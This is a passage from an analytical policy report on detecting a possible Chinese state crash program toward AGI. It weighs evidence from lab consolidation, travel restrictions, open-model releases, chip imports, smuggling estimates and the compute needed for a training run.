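The team reports one success and one failure from its early work. The success concerns Xiamen University, where the AGI researcher Hugo de Garis ran a "China-Brain Project" from 2008 to 2011. A 2017 survey of the world's AGI programs dropped Xiamen from its inventory. When Hannas and colleagues searched again in 2021, they found a reinvigorated AI institute with an unusually large number of tenured and tenure-track posts. One of its professors had said that the key to AGI was solving "catastrophic forgetting", the tendency of AI systems to lose old skills as they learn new ones. Researchers at the university had also written 93 papers with Tencent and 46 with Huawei, which both had their own AGI research.

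Hannas and colleagues concluded that AGI research was probably returning to Xiamen, if it had ever left. They did not find an active AGI program there, but dismissed this as "likely a distinction without a difference". The difference matters a great deal to a warning analyst. They also did not compare Xiamen with similar universities, many of which may write papers with Tencent and hire AI professors, so nobody can say how much the evidence should count.

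The team had been following Chinese AI for years when it overlooked a much larger development in Wuhan. In May 2021, the city opened its AI computing center, and the Institute of Automation and its partners announced the AGI platform described earlier. Looking back, the team found earlier signs in data it already had. In 2020 it had compiled Chinese science foundation grants for research linking AI and the brain, which averaged about $115,000. Two grants to professors at one Wuhan university were worth $10.2 million and $2.8 million, but the team had treated them as outliers and left them out of its totals.

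An analyst looking for an unusual concentration of effort should start with the two extreme values, even though a statistician might reasonably drop them before taking an average. An indications chronology of the kind Grabo recommended would have listed the grants alongside the AGI conferences that a Wuhan professor had been sponsoring since 2016, and the city might have stood out sooner.

Some of the other evidence on Wuhan looks weaker on inspection. The team was surprised that one Wuhan University school ranked second in China for AI papers in Chinese journals in 2020. The same school had ranked first in 2015, so its 2020 rank was not a sign of anything new.

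Hannas and colleagues found no ready-made set of indicators for general AI like those for weapons of mass destruction, because experts don't agree on what the goal is and there is no earlier case to learn from. Better data would not solve this problem. They distinguish watchboarding, which assumes progress toward a defined end, from monitoring, which they describe as "observation without expectation". Their pilot falls somewhere between the two. Analysts can use it to detect changes in Wuhan, but they have no agreed threshold for alerting the White House.

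They asked for a staff of about eleven, more than half of them Chinese linguists, to keep the system running. They thought no existing intelligence agency was suited to take responsibility for it, and they saw no will to create a new agency.

### What officials would want to know

A RAND exercise gives some idea of what would happen if a warning reached the White House. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of a scenario called Two Moonshots, in which participants advised the president in a meeting led by a simulated national security adviser. They first received intelligence reports that the Chinese Communist Party had decided to spend $200 billion on a program to reach AGI within 12 months. Then a leading American AI company said it had crossed a performance threshold it regarded as AGI and asked for government support.

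The participants had to judge whether 12 months was realistic and whether the American company's threshold meant anything, but they had no ready way to check either claim. Their advice depended heavily on the answers. Those who thought the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage wanted a more aggressive response, even if it meant bypassing the government's usual procedures. Girven, writing about the wider RAND series, lists credible technical verification and rapid analysis of AI threats among the needs that came up repeatedly.

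The exercise is good evidence that officials would want a watch, but not that one would work, because the scenario told participants about the program and discovering it is the hardest part. The exercise also suggests that a watch would need to assess a program as well as detect it. A team of linguists and database specialists could report that China had set a 12-month deadline, but it would need AI engineers to judge whether the deadline was plausible.

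In a 2026 CNAS report, Jacob Stokes recommends that the United States develop a technically sophisticated way to track both the inputs to AGI and the key performance thresholds of frontier systems. He separately recommends rehearsing when it might intervene against a Chinese program. Tracking inputs such as chips and electricity helps analysts estimate what a state could attempt, but they need performance data to judge what it has achieved. Performance is fairly easy to measure when Chinese labs release their models for anyone to download. A secret program would release nothing, so only its managers would know the test scores. Stokes also warns that AGI may not arrive at a single, observable moment, in which case a team waiting for one threshold could wait too long.

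### What Washington has ordered

The Special Competitive Studies Project's *Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)* (2025), a January memo to the incoming president, proposed assigning the watch on foreign AGI programs to the government's existing counter-proliferation organizations, which already deal with chemical, biological and radiological weapons. The memo also called for several American AGI "moonshots" modeled on the Manhattan Project, including a computing cluster on a military base under a general. A Chinese analyst watching the United States would have to record the moonshot proposal too, and note that it came from a think tank.

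The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 told agencies to monitor "foreign frontier AI projects that may have national security implications". *White House Issues Long-Awaited AI Action Plan*, a summary by the law firm Akin Gump, says the work involves the Energy Department, the National Security Council and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing office in the Commerce Department. The House Science Committee (2026) says CAISI tests the most advanced American and foreign models. This testing is the closest public match to Stokes's idea of tracking performance. The *2025 AI Action Plan* also tells CAISI to study Chinese models, but that instruction appears in a passage about free speech and ideological bias.

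*FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535* (2025), part of the annual U.S. defense authorization act, requires the Pentagon to create an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee by April 1, 2026. The committee must assess where adversaries are heading with AI, explicitly including "any pursuit or development" of AGI. According to DefenseScoop (2025), it must also develop options for defending against such technology. Its report to Congress is due by January 31, 2027, and the Pentagon must publish the unclassified part.

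The committee has a real mandate, but it is a poor substitute for a permanent watch. Its members include the deputy secretary of defense and the vice chiefs of the armed services, who have many other duties and need to meet only once every three months. They must also write policy for the Pentagon's own use of advanced AI. The committee's authority expires at the end of 2027.

The Senate's intelligence bill for 2027 has a whole title on AI, yet the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Report to Accompany S. 4615* (2026) describes no provision in it for watching foreign AGI programs. The nearest is a requirement that the Director of National Intelligence assess the risks of AI exports before the Commerce Department licenses them. The bill does create a task force to warn of a Chinese attack on Taiwan, so the senators were evidently willing to order a dedicated warning team for a danger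 that is easy to define. The bill has a classified annex, so it may provide for more than the public text shows.

The U.S. Senate's *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) would make a watch harder to staff by closing the intelligence agencies' Foreign Languages Program, which supports languages critical to their work. Hannas and colleagues argue that nobody can track Chinese technology without reading Chinese, because most of the valuable material exists only in that language.

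The House Permanent Select Committee on Intelligence passed its own version in July 2026, and its chairman said the bill had a particularly strong focus on the global AI race. According to Federal News Network's *AI, audits and OSINT featured in House intel bill* (2026), the bill would create a chief AI officer for the intelligence agencies and reform their use of open sources. Those reforms could help a future watch on foreign AGI programs, but they would not create one.

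China has had a far larger open-source effort for decades. Hannas and colleagues date its network for collecting foreign scientific and technical information to 1958 and say it concentrates mainly on the United States. CSET's *Peer Watch* puts the network's staff at an estimated 100,000 analysts and mentions a newer AI-based platform called Supermind. Size alone doesn't make the network a model for an AGI watch, because Hannas and colleagues say it serves more to find foreign technology worth acquiring than to give early warning.

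The CSET researchers have continued on a smaller scale. CSET's *China's Cognitive AI Research* reviewed Chinese papers from 2018 to 2022 and found that most covered routine applications, but that a significant body of work dealt with possible precursors of AGI. It concluded that China's stated interest in AGI was genuine. That supports Johnson's view that Chinese state bodies want AGI, but it offers little evidence about whether anyone has ordered a rush to build it.

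### What open sources can't show

The most telling signs of a crash program would be secret. A team reading journals and news sites won't see an order to merge two labs or a classified schedule for allocating chips. Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026) found a similar problem in *Signals in the Noise*, which studied how outsiders might detect AI systems operating beyond human control. After 14 expert interviews, they judged open-source intelligence "complementary, not primary", because many of the most revealing traces are in private company records. They still thought it worth building now, partly because its findings can be used to argue for access to those records.

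The objection is right about individual documents, but secrecy also leaves gaps that outsiders can notice if they know what was there before. To notice that 40 leading researchers have stopped publishing, they need a record of who those researchers were and how often they published. Suppose that researchers disappear in this way in 40 percent of crash programs and 4 percent of ordinary industrial policies. The likelihood ratio is 10, enough to raise the probability of a crash program from 5 percent to about 34 percent. A team with a complete database might notice every such disappearance, while casual observers might notice a quarter of them. A disappearance would be equally strong evidence for both groups, but if a crash program existed, the team would have a 40 percent chance of seeing one and the casual observers only 10 percent. The team would also learn slightly more from seeing no disappearances,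 though not enough to rule out a program.

Governments also have spies, satellites and intercepted communications, and open sources can help them decide where to direct them. Two grants roughly 25 and 90 times the usual size would have been a good reason to look more closely at Wuhan.

Even public evidence often goes unused. Oliver Guest of IAPS, an AI policy research group, writes that DeepSeek seemed to catch many American policymakers completely off guard, although some open sources had been discussing its importance for months. A watch could have helped only if someone in authority had been reading its reports. It would be much less likely to detect a small project whose staff had never been prominent enough to enter the database. Hannas and colleagues concede that they may have overlooked a transformative development "in a provincial lab or hiding in plain sight".

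## State takeover of AI labs and new secrecy rules

A team watching for a crash program would pay most attention to *consolidation*, the merging of labs, staff or computing power under one owner or chain of command. The team would also watch for new secrecy rules, because a state that had gathered its resources for AGI would want to keep the results to itself.

One reason to treat consolidation as the strongest sign is that labs can finish a very large training run sooner by pooling their chips. Suppose five labs own 20,000 AI chips each, and the run would occupy 100,000 chips for three months. A single lab would need about 15 months. If the state put all five clusters under one manager and linked them well enough to work together, the run would take three. Good researchers are also scarce, and rival labs waste some of their time repeating each other's failed experiments.

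Ordinary policy usually spreads these resources out. *China's Approach to AI* (Yu, 2026) quotes the official slogan "The government builds the stage, enterprises put on the show". Local politics has the same effect. According to Asia Society, regional leaders' careers depend on jobs, business and tax growth, innovation and social stability. A governor who gave up a leading lab to a national project would do worse on most of these measures. Beijing would therefore probably have to overrule local officials to merge labs from different provinces, which a government seldom does just to promote an industry.

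In 2015 Beijing merged the country's two big train makers, largely to stop them from undercutting each other abroad. China's AI companies have been fighting price wars since 2024, and a government with no interest in AGI might merge them for the same reason. An analyst would therefore need to see what the merged company did next. A firm that merged to end a price war would raise its prices and keep selling, while a crash program would move staff and chips away from paying customers.

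### A ladder of state control

A state can take control of a lab by degrees, and each degree leaves different traces.

| Form of control | What outsiders might see | Common innocent reason |
|---|---|---|
| Party cells and "golden shares" | A Party branch in the company, or a state fund with about 1 percent of the shares and a board seat | Supervising what the company publishes |
| State procurement | Government contracts, or subsidies for customers who buy the lab's models | Creating demand for a young industry |
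| Compulsory sharing of compute | Orders reserving part of a private cluster, or commercial customers losing service | Using idle data centers during a chip shortage |
| Seconded staff | Researchers from rival firms listing the same new employer, or going quiet in the same month | A joint project on standards or safety testing |
| Forced merger | New company registrations and the sudden departure of founders | Rescuing weak firms or ending a price war |
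| Outright ownership | The state holds most of the votes and picks the chief executive | A bailout |

Party cells and golden shares (small state holdings with special rights) are almost useless as warning signs. In 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT came out, a state-backed firm took 1 percent of ByteDance's main Beijing subsidiary and the right to name one of its three directors. Officials most likely wanted a say over news and video. Procurement is little better as a warning sign, because the state can have commercial reasons to spend on AI. *Two Loops* (Luong 2026), a paper for a US congressional commission, reports that Beijing subsidizes access to AI models, partly because Chinese customers are reluctant to pay for software.

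The ladder measures how much control the state has, which only roughly matches how strongly that control indicates a crash program. A state can order the best people from three rival companies to work in one building without owning any of the companies. Seconding staff this way would be a more alarming sign than a majority shareholding. The shareholding gives the state more control, but the state can still leave the lab alone.

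No country is known to have taken full control of all its leading AI labs, so the best-known account of such a takeover is fiction. In *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, China nationalizes its AI research in mid-2026 and creates a "Centralized Development Zone" at the Tianwan nuclear power plant. Researchers from the leading companies join a group led by an invented firm, DeepCent, and are due to move into secure housing on the site. The group controls nearly half of China's AI computing power, and more than 80 percent of new chips go to the zone.

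Nobody has reported anything like this in the real China. The scenario is useful because it shows how several rare signs could appear together, but it would make a poor template for a warning list because its zone has nearly everything in one place and is therefore easy to find. A real program that used existing data centers in four provinces and let researchers live at home would leave far fewer traces.

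### Labs, owners and computing networks in 2026

DeepSeek offers the best evidence of growing state ownership among the leading Chinese labs. Lin reported in June 2026 that a state-backed fund would lead its first big funding round. In the final deal, however, investors had to put their money into a partnership managed by the founder, Liang Wenfeng, according to The Business Times' *China’s DeepSeek closes over 50 billion yuan funding with unusual deal structure* (2026). State investors supplied only 2 percent of the round.

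They supplied about 27 percent of the next funding round, which raised 105.5 billion yuan ($15.8 billion) in October. These figures come from 凤凰网's *刚刚，梁文锋千亿融资细节曝光* (2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by The Information. China Mobile, China Telecom and several financial institutions each put in between 2 billion and 8 billion yuan.

An analyst who tracked only money would see state participation in DeepSeek rise more than tenfold within months, but would miss the limits on investors' voting rights. In the first round, every investor except the national AI fund had to give up voting rights and promise to hold its shares for five years, unless the company went public sooner. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* (2026) found China Mobile and China Telecom listed in another partnership, set up for the second round. If this partnership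 works like the first one, these state companies have paid for a share of DeepSeek without gaining any say in how Liang runs it.

DeepSeek also had commercial reasons for the size of the October round. Nvidia server prices in China were rising fast, and the company wanted reserves in case the AI boom collapsed. The investment would be stronger evidence of a state takeover if state shareholders gained a majority of the votes or replaced Liang.

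By early December 2026 no forced merger of leading Chinese labs was publicly known, but the field had shrunk. Asia Society's visitors to the World AI Conference in July saw far fewer models on show than the 100 or more of a year earlier. Price wars are enough to explain the drop. To tell market failure from state direction, an analyst could track where the researchers who lost their jobs went. If they scattered among competing companies, the market was probably at work. It would be much more suspicious if most of them turned up at one state institute.

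Asia Society also reports that central and local governments want shares in AI startups, and that firms that plan to expand abroad often resist because state ownership can hurt them there. Their resistance is mild evidence against a crash program, since a government in a hurry could insist on the shares.

National computing networks can be mistaken for consolidation. Under its "East Data, West Computing" project, launched in 2022, China has built clusters of data centers in Guizhou, Gansu, Ningxia and Inner Mongolia. Yu explains that land and electricity are cheaper there, and that state and private companies compete to profit from the new infrastructure. The network would become a warning sign if officials reserved a large part of it for one project and turned other customers away.

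Much of the most important computing isn't on this network. According to Asia Society, Chinese labs still train their leading models largely on advanced Nvidia chips that they use through partners outside China. Running a secret program on machines in another country would be very risky for a state, so a sudden move to bring these training runs home would deserve attention. American restrictions on foreign data centers could force the same move, and an indications chronology would help to show whether the restrictions or the move came first.

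### Foreign deals

Beijing has also become stricter about who may buy Chinese AI companies. The main case is Manus, which makes an AI agent that browses the web and writes reports. Its parent company had offices in Beijing and Wuhan until the summer of 2025, when it laid off staff in China and rebranded Manus as a Singapore company, according to *Facebook parent Meta to unwind US$2 billion Manus AI deal* (2026). Meta bought Manus that December. CISTEC's *《出入国管理に関する国務院の規定》* (2026), a Japanese note on export controls, says Chinese authorities reportedly barred the chief executive from leaving the country in March 2026. They ordered the sale undone in April.

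The case ended with the founders back in charge. Manus told users on 11 August that it would become independent again, and by early September it was operating on its own. Its ownership was still unsettled, according to China Money Network's *Manus Resumes Independent Operations After China Blocks Meta’s $2 Billion Deal* (2026). Tencent had been in talks since July to become the largest shareholder in a buyback worth at least $2 billion.

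This outcome fits technology protection better than a crash program. China Money Network's *Tencent Enters Talks to Acquire Manus After Meta’s Deal Falls Through* (2026) says regulators objected that Manus had moved to Singapore without their approval. The company also built its agent around Western language models, so it had no leading model of its own for the state to seize. Blocking the sale of a lab like Moonshot and then moving its researchers to a state institute would fit a crash program better.

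New rules have made such interventions easier. State Council Order 837, which has governed Chinese investment abroad since 1 July 2026, lets the government review overseas deals on security grounds and order investors to sell their shares, the Jerusalem Post reports. It also restricts sending technical staff abroad in connection with prohibited exports, according to the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Why Open Societies Need an AI Talent Strategy*. The rules apply to investment in general, so their existence is very weak evidence of a crash AGI program. Analysts would learn more from which deals officials stop.

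### Passports and travel

Secrecy rules are weaker evidence of a crash program than a merger is, even when they look dramatic, because governments can impose them much more easily and do so for many reasons.

China has tightened travel rules for AI staff in steps. In March 2025 officials reportedly advised AI executives not to visit the United States, according to The Decoder's *China reportedly now requires top AI researchers to get permission*. On 26 May 2026 Bloomberg Law's *China Expands Travel Curbs to Top AI Talent at Private Firms* reported that important AI staff at private firms, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, now needed official approval to go abroad. By late September the spouses and children of some executives at AI and chip companies also needed approval, even for short trips, according to InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій. Влада Китаю обмежує виїзд із країни фахівцям*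 (2026), a Ukrainian summary of Bloomberg's reporting.

China's State Council Order 841, a published rule, took effect at about the same time, on 15 September. It lets ministries impose exit bans on citizens who break technology-trade rules in ways that may endanger industrial or technological security. Officials need not tell the person about the ban if doing so could affect national security, according to Sinocism's English translation, *Regulation of the State Council on Exit and Entry Administration* (2026).

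According to the lawyers Song and Guan (2026), the order requires an actual violation, and the government can't use it against people merely because of their job or employer. TIMEWELL (2026), a company that examined the order from a Japanese point of view, had found no reported use of this power by 6 November. The unpublished approval system that Bloomberg describes is more informative than the order because it singles people out for the work they do.

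Even so, the travel restrictions have a good innocent explanation. China has long controlled the travel of sensitive researchers and executives of state-owned companies, and it now has private AI labs whose staff know things that foreign competitors would pay for. Bloomberg's sources said officials grew more worried about losing talent after the Manus sale. The restrictions also cover chip executives, which suggests a general effort to protect technology, or the crash program in semiconductors that Chan describes.

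Travel limits keep knowledge from foreigners, but the managers of a secret AGI project would also want to keep it from rival Chinese labs and from most of their own company's employees. The limits would therefore be much stronger evidence of such a project if the people who need travel approval also stopped speaking at conferences inside China, stopped publishing in Chinese, and left their old employers at about the same time. Formal classification of their research would be even stronger evidence. Outsiders would rarely see the classification order, but they might notice job advertisements that suddenly required security clearance.

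### What open releases reveal

Luong describes strong state support for *open-weight* models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, because they spread Chinese AI quickly and reduce dependence on foreign technology. Allowing open release during a crash program would be odd, since American labs can download the models too. Each new release suggests that officials did not think that model was too valuable to share.

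Open release reveals much less about the models a lab keeps private. A lab may work on a successor for months before outsiders hear of it, and it can publish a weaker model while using a stronger one internally. The weights also usually come without the training data or a full account of the methods. Open releases are therefore decent evidence of what a lab could do some months ago, but a poor guide to its current work.

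According to a 2025 essay in The Wire China, Beijing's support for open models was unlikely to fade soon. Reuters and the Financial Times reported that by July 2026 officials were considering export limits, after meeting with companies about restricting foreign access to the best models, including some not yet released. Asia Society offers three possible reasons why lab leaders had still felt no pressure to close their models: the labs hadn't been told, the government was divided, or the planned limits were narrower than a general ban on open weights.

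Those reports make open release less useful as an indicator. Suppose leading labs would keep publishing their models in 60 percent of cases with a crash program, as cover or because the secret work is elsewhere, and in 95 percent of cases without one. If an analyst starts with a 5 percent probability of a crash program, continued release lowers it to about 3.2 percent, and an end to releases raises it to about 30 percent. But if export controls or commercial motives would end open releases in 30 percent of cases without a crash program, instead of 5 percent, an end to releases raises the probability only to about 6.6 percent.

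Labs often close their models for commercial reasons. American labs have kept most of their best models closed for years to protect trade secrets, and Chinese lab leaders said Alibaba had closed some of its models for business reasons. A closure would be stronger evidence of state secrecy rules if it happened at every leading lab in the same month and applied to Chinese customers as well, since an export control would leave those customers with access.

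### A crash program inside private companies

A state might also run a crash program without taking over any lab. The Manhattan Project relied on private contractors such as DuPont, and Huawei coordinates much of China's semiconductor effort today. Beijing could sign a secret contract with one AI company, supply it with chips and have a few hundred of its employees work only on the program. Company records would show no merger or change of owner.

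DeepSeek would suit such an arrangement well. Asia Society says it has no conventional business model and that its valuation rests partly on the expectation of state support. At most companies, neglecting customers for a government project would soon anger shareholders, and outsiders would hear about it. But many of DeepSeek's shareholders have given up their votes and agreed to wait five years. The company is especially hard to interpret because Liang already seems devoted to AGI and might do much of what a state program would do without any order from Beijing.

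This objection is serious, but hiding a program inside one company would probably slow it down, because one company has only some of the country's best researchers. To use the rest, the state would have to make rival firms share people and methods, and many more employees and investors would then know about the program.

An absence of mergers should also give analysts only limited comfort, because a crash program could run inside private companies. If half of all crash programs would run that way, and visible consolidation almost never happened without a crash program, seeing no consolidation would lower the probability of a crash program only from 5 percent to about 2.6 percent. A program hidden this way would still need chips, and an analyst might notice one company getting far more of them than its business could use.

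## Chip purchases and the gathering of computing power

Analysts looking for a hidden program's chips can estimate how many AI chips a country has and try to find out who is using them. The second task matters more for warning, because a national total can grow quickly without any secret program.

### Counting a country's chips

The usual method is a sum:

total = domestic production + legal imports + smuggled chips + chips rented abroad − chips retired

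Chips differ greatly in speed, so analysts convert them to *H100-equivalents* by dividing a chip's rated speed by that of Nvidia's H100. The H100 performs 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, according to the *AI Chip Users Documentation* from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware. The unit can mislead because it leaves out memory speed. Nvidia's H20, designed to comply with American export rules, counts as only 0.15 of an H100, but its fast memory arguably makes it better than the H100 for running finished models.

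In spring 2026, ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* applied the method to China and reached these figures:

| Source of chips | H100-equivalents | 90 percent range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Smuggling | 452,000 | 193,500 to 1,345,000 |
| Domestic production | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1,100,000 |
| Rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1,800,000 |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 to 4.8 million |

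The range for the total runs roughly from the sum of the four low ends to the sum of the four high ends. That overstates the uncertainty unless all four estimates are wrong in the same direction. But the largest item is also the one ChinaTalk rates least reliable, because cloud companies don't disclose how much computing power they rent to Chinese customers.

ChinaTalk did not subtract chips that have burned out. This probably matters little so far, because the oldest Nvidia chips in the count, the A100s that China bought before October 2022, make up only about 2 percent of the total.

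Other estimates are roughly consistent with this one. A second ChinaTalk analyst also got about 2.8 million by working backwards from how much computing China's AI companies seem to need, though with much more guessing. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates from customs records that about 10 percent of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in China, and 72 percent in the United States. ChinaTalk's figure for chips physically in China, about 1.8 million, is 9 percent of the world total it uses. ChinaTalk took much of its data from Epoch AI, however, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

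Official Chinese totals are hard to compare with these. *China's AI compute centers* (Tao, 2025) gives 788 exaflops for June 2025, equivalent to about 800,000 H100s. A reader of ChinaTalk's article pointed to an official speech that put the total at 1,590 exaflops by the end of that year. Either China doubled its capacity in six months or officials changed what they were counting.

Chip smuggling is difficult to measure. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimated it in two ways, from the chips missing from legal supply chains and from the number of gray-market sellers in China and how much each one sells. Public allegations covered almost 300,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, and Epoch AI guessed that journalists and prosecutors had found between 10 and 80 percent of the trade. Its combined estimate was 660,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

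Trade records also suggest a large hidden flow of servers to China. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. C4ADS (2026) studied six months of government records and says its count of diverted chips almost certainly understates the volume.

These estimates can jump when nothing has happened in China. ChinaTalk raised its estimate of chips smuggled in 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000 after American prosecutors accused Supermicro employees of diverting billions of dollars' worth of servers. An analyst could have mistaken this 30 percent increase for a surge, but it came entirely from one indictment about chips already shipped.

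Domestic production can also lag the decisions behind it. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make about 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, equivalent to 880,000 H100s, which is less than 4 percent of Nvidia's output. The main bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that feeds data to an AI chip. Around 430,000 of these chips use foreign memory that Huawei had stockpiled or smuggled in by the end of 2025, and Epoch AI assumes the stockpile will run out this year. Part of the 2026 increase therefore reflects decisions Huawei made one or two years earlier. With Chinese memory alone, Huawei's output could stay at around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028.

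### What Washington allows and Beijing buys

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. It tightened the rules a year later and began requiring a license for the H20 in April 2025. When Washington lifted the H20 restriction that July, China restricted imports of the chip. Washington loosened its rules again in late 2025, and Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* describes Nvidia preparing to export the H200, which is several times faster than the H20. Under the Commerce Department's rule, such exports should not divert chips from American customers, but IFP, a Washington think tank, says the rule includes no method for checking this.

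Beijing has restricted chip purchases more tightly than Washington has. In *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology*, Lohn (2026) told a congressional commission on 30 April that, according to the US commerce secretary, China had not yet bought any of the newly permitted chips. That fits the import limits Chan and Lin describe. However, American rules generally let Chinese companies rent chips in other countries, subject to sanctions lists and restrictions on what they do with them.

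This leaves a lot of demand waiting on decisions by two governments. CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit* calculates that three million H200s would give China more computing power than it could produce at home until 2028 or 2029. An H200 does arithmetic about as fast as an H100, so the purchase would also roughly double ChinaTalk's total. If Beijing approved it, the import figures would look alarming, but ordinary companies that had waited years for chips would place the same orders, so an analyst would learn more from who received the chips than from how many were imported.

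### From a national total to one user

According to Epoch AI, the computing power of AI chips sold worldwide each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. A Chinese company that bought 2.5 times as much computing power as last year would only be keeping pace with the global market.

*Aggregation*, the gathering of chips from many owners for one user, is much less common. At present China's chips are scattered. Hanso (2025), in *More than Meets the AI*, counts 633 large data centers in the country in 2023, along with 14 national supercomputing centers. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* gives the division of Huawei's chips among many developers as one reason why they were not enough to train the largest models. A crash program would have to overcome this, and outsiders might notice some of the effects:

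- Suppliers send chips to a buyer who didn't order them. Alibaba or Tencent might tell investors that a shipment had not arrived, while the chipmaker reported record deliveries.
- Companies cancel data centers they have already announced, or chipmakers return their deposits. A new export ban could also cause this.
- Cloud providers ration chips, turn away new customers or end contracts early. In May 2026 Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reported that demand for AI output seemed to be growing much faster than supply, so cloud shortages can be purely commercial.
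- One buyer orders networking equipment in bulk. Huawei links 384 of its chips with 6,912 optical modules, according to Forrester's *Huawei Just Raised The Stakes*, or 18 modules per chip. At that ratio a 50,000-chip cluster needs 900,000 modules. The order might be visible before the chips arrive, but any company building a large cluster has to place one.

A commercial boom could produce all four effects at once, so counting them as separate evidence could greatly overstate the probability of a crash program. Suppose each effect is three times as likely with a crash program as without one. If the effects were independent, their combined likelihood ratio would be 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81, enough to raise the probability of a program from 5 percent to 81 percent. If they all come from one boom, the ratio may be little more than 3, which would raise the probability only to about 14 percent.

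To tell a state program from a boom, an analyst can check who ended up with the chips. In a boom, prices rise and the chips go to whichever companies can pay, whereas a state program diverts them from several rich companies that were willing to pay to one user with no obvious source of revenue.

A large cluster alone is weak evidence of a crash AGI program. Meituan, best known for food delivery, says it trained a model on 50,000 Chinese-made chips, a claim examined in Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims*. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that Huawei's data center in Inner Mongolia grew from 19,000 H100-equivalents in June 2025 to 81,000 in August 2026. Huawei owns those chips, but an observer can't tell from their number whether it rents them to many customers or reserves them for one.

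Public data on clusters are worse than data on national totals. Staff at the Federal Reserve (2026) treat the known Chinese systems as a lower bound and leave China out of their chart of planned clusters because they have too little information. The absence of a suspicious cluster from a public database is therefore weak evidence that none exists.

A Chinese analyst would have more data on the United States but a harder time interpreting it. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held about 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*, Google DeepMind alone may have had between 1 million and 2.5 million H100-equivalents, which is close to the total for all of China. American companies reached this concentration by competing with each other, so the analyst would need to look for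 a different sign of a crash program, such as the government reserving a large part of one company's chips.

### How many chips one training run needs

To judge whether a cluster is big enough to matter, analysts convert the size of a training run into chips:

chips needed = total operations ÷ (useful operations per second per chip × seconds)

A training run of 10^26 operations, a size that some AI laws use as a threshold, would need about 29,000 H100s to finish in 100 days, assuming each chip does 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second. With only 10,000 chips, it would take about 290 days.

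These answers assume that an H100, which can do about 10^15 operations per second at 16-bit precision, puts 40 percent of that speed into useful work. The rest is lost mostly while chips wait for data. They also assume that nothing breaks down and that the developers get the run right the first time. Training at 8-bit precision with the same efficiency would cut the number of H100s to about 15,000. Huawei's 910C has about 77 percent of the H100's rated speed, so the 16-bit run would need about 38,000 of them at the same efficiency. If Huawei's less mature software got only 25 percent of the rated speed, the run would need about 60,000.

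Even so, 29,000 H100s are only about 1 percent of ChinaTalk's total for China, so China has enough chips for such a run despite any plausible error in that total. At 40 percent efficiency, Huawei's Inner Mongolia site could finish one in about 36 days.

### Anthropic's disclosure

*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published on 4 December 2026 by Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, gives data on how the company's models have improved over time (Kaplan, 2026). The most important figure for warning comes from Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), which reports that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10^26 operations in training. Until recently, many outsiders assumed that the best models needed considerably larger runs.

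Kaplan's colleague Sam McCandlish said outsiders had generally overestimated Anthropic's training compute, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). He attributed much of the recent progress to better algorithms. Since June, Anthropic has recommended that regulators lower their threshold to 10^25 operations. By the formula above, a run of that size needs about 2,900 H100s for 100 days, which is 0.1% of ChinaTalk's total for China.

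A crash AGI program may be hard to detect by counting chips if it needs only a small cluster. In *backslashN's Shortform*, backslashN (2026), a pseudonymous writer on the forum LessWrong, argued that small unmonitored clusters may soon be dangerous, if they aren't already, which would undermine proposed international agreements that rely on monitoring large ones. Another commenter, Vladimir Nesov, first guessed that one group of Claude models took about 50,000 H100s to train, then lowered the guess to 25,000. If the lower guess is right, an alarm set at 50,000 chips would have missed that training.

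Nesov also pointed out that "most" models does not mean all, and Anthropic's largest may have used more. Nesov guesses that one of them used about 3 × 10^26 operations and that a successor planned for 2027 will use about 1.5 × 10^27. Those runs would need about 87,000 and 430,000 H100s for 100 days. If Nesov is right, the largest models still require clusters that are hard to hide. McCandlish also believes that Anthropic trains more efficiently than its competitors, so another lab might need more chips for the same result.

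A lab needs chips for more than the final training run. Researchers test many ideas in smaller experiments, most of which fail, and a finished model uses chips every time someone runs it. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, far more than the cost of running 29,000 chips for 100 days.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a simple model of how much experiments matter:

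software progress ∝ (research labor)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

Under this model, a secret program with as much research labor as a leading lab but a tenth of its research compute would progress about 35 percent as fast, since 0.1^0.45 ≈ 0.35. The exponents are rough, and Tadepalli's main conclusion doesn't depend on them. But if compute matters even roughly this much, a state racing to reach AGI first would want far more chips than one training run requires. It would want still more if it planned to run thousands of copies of the finished system.

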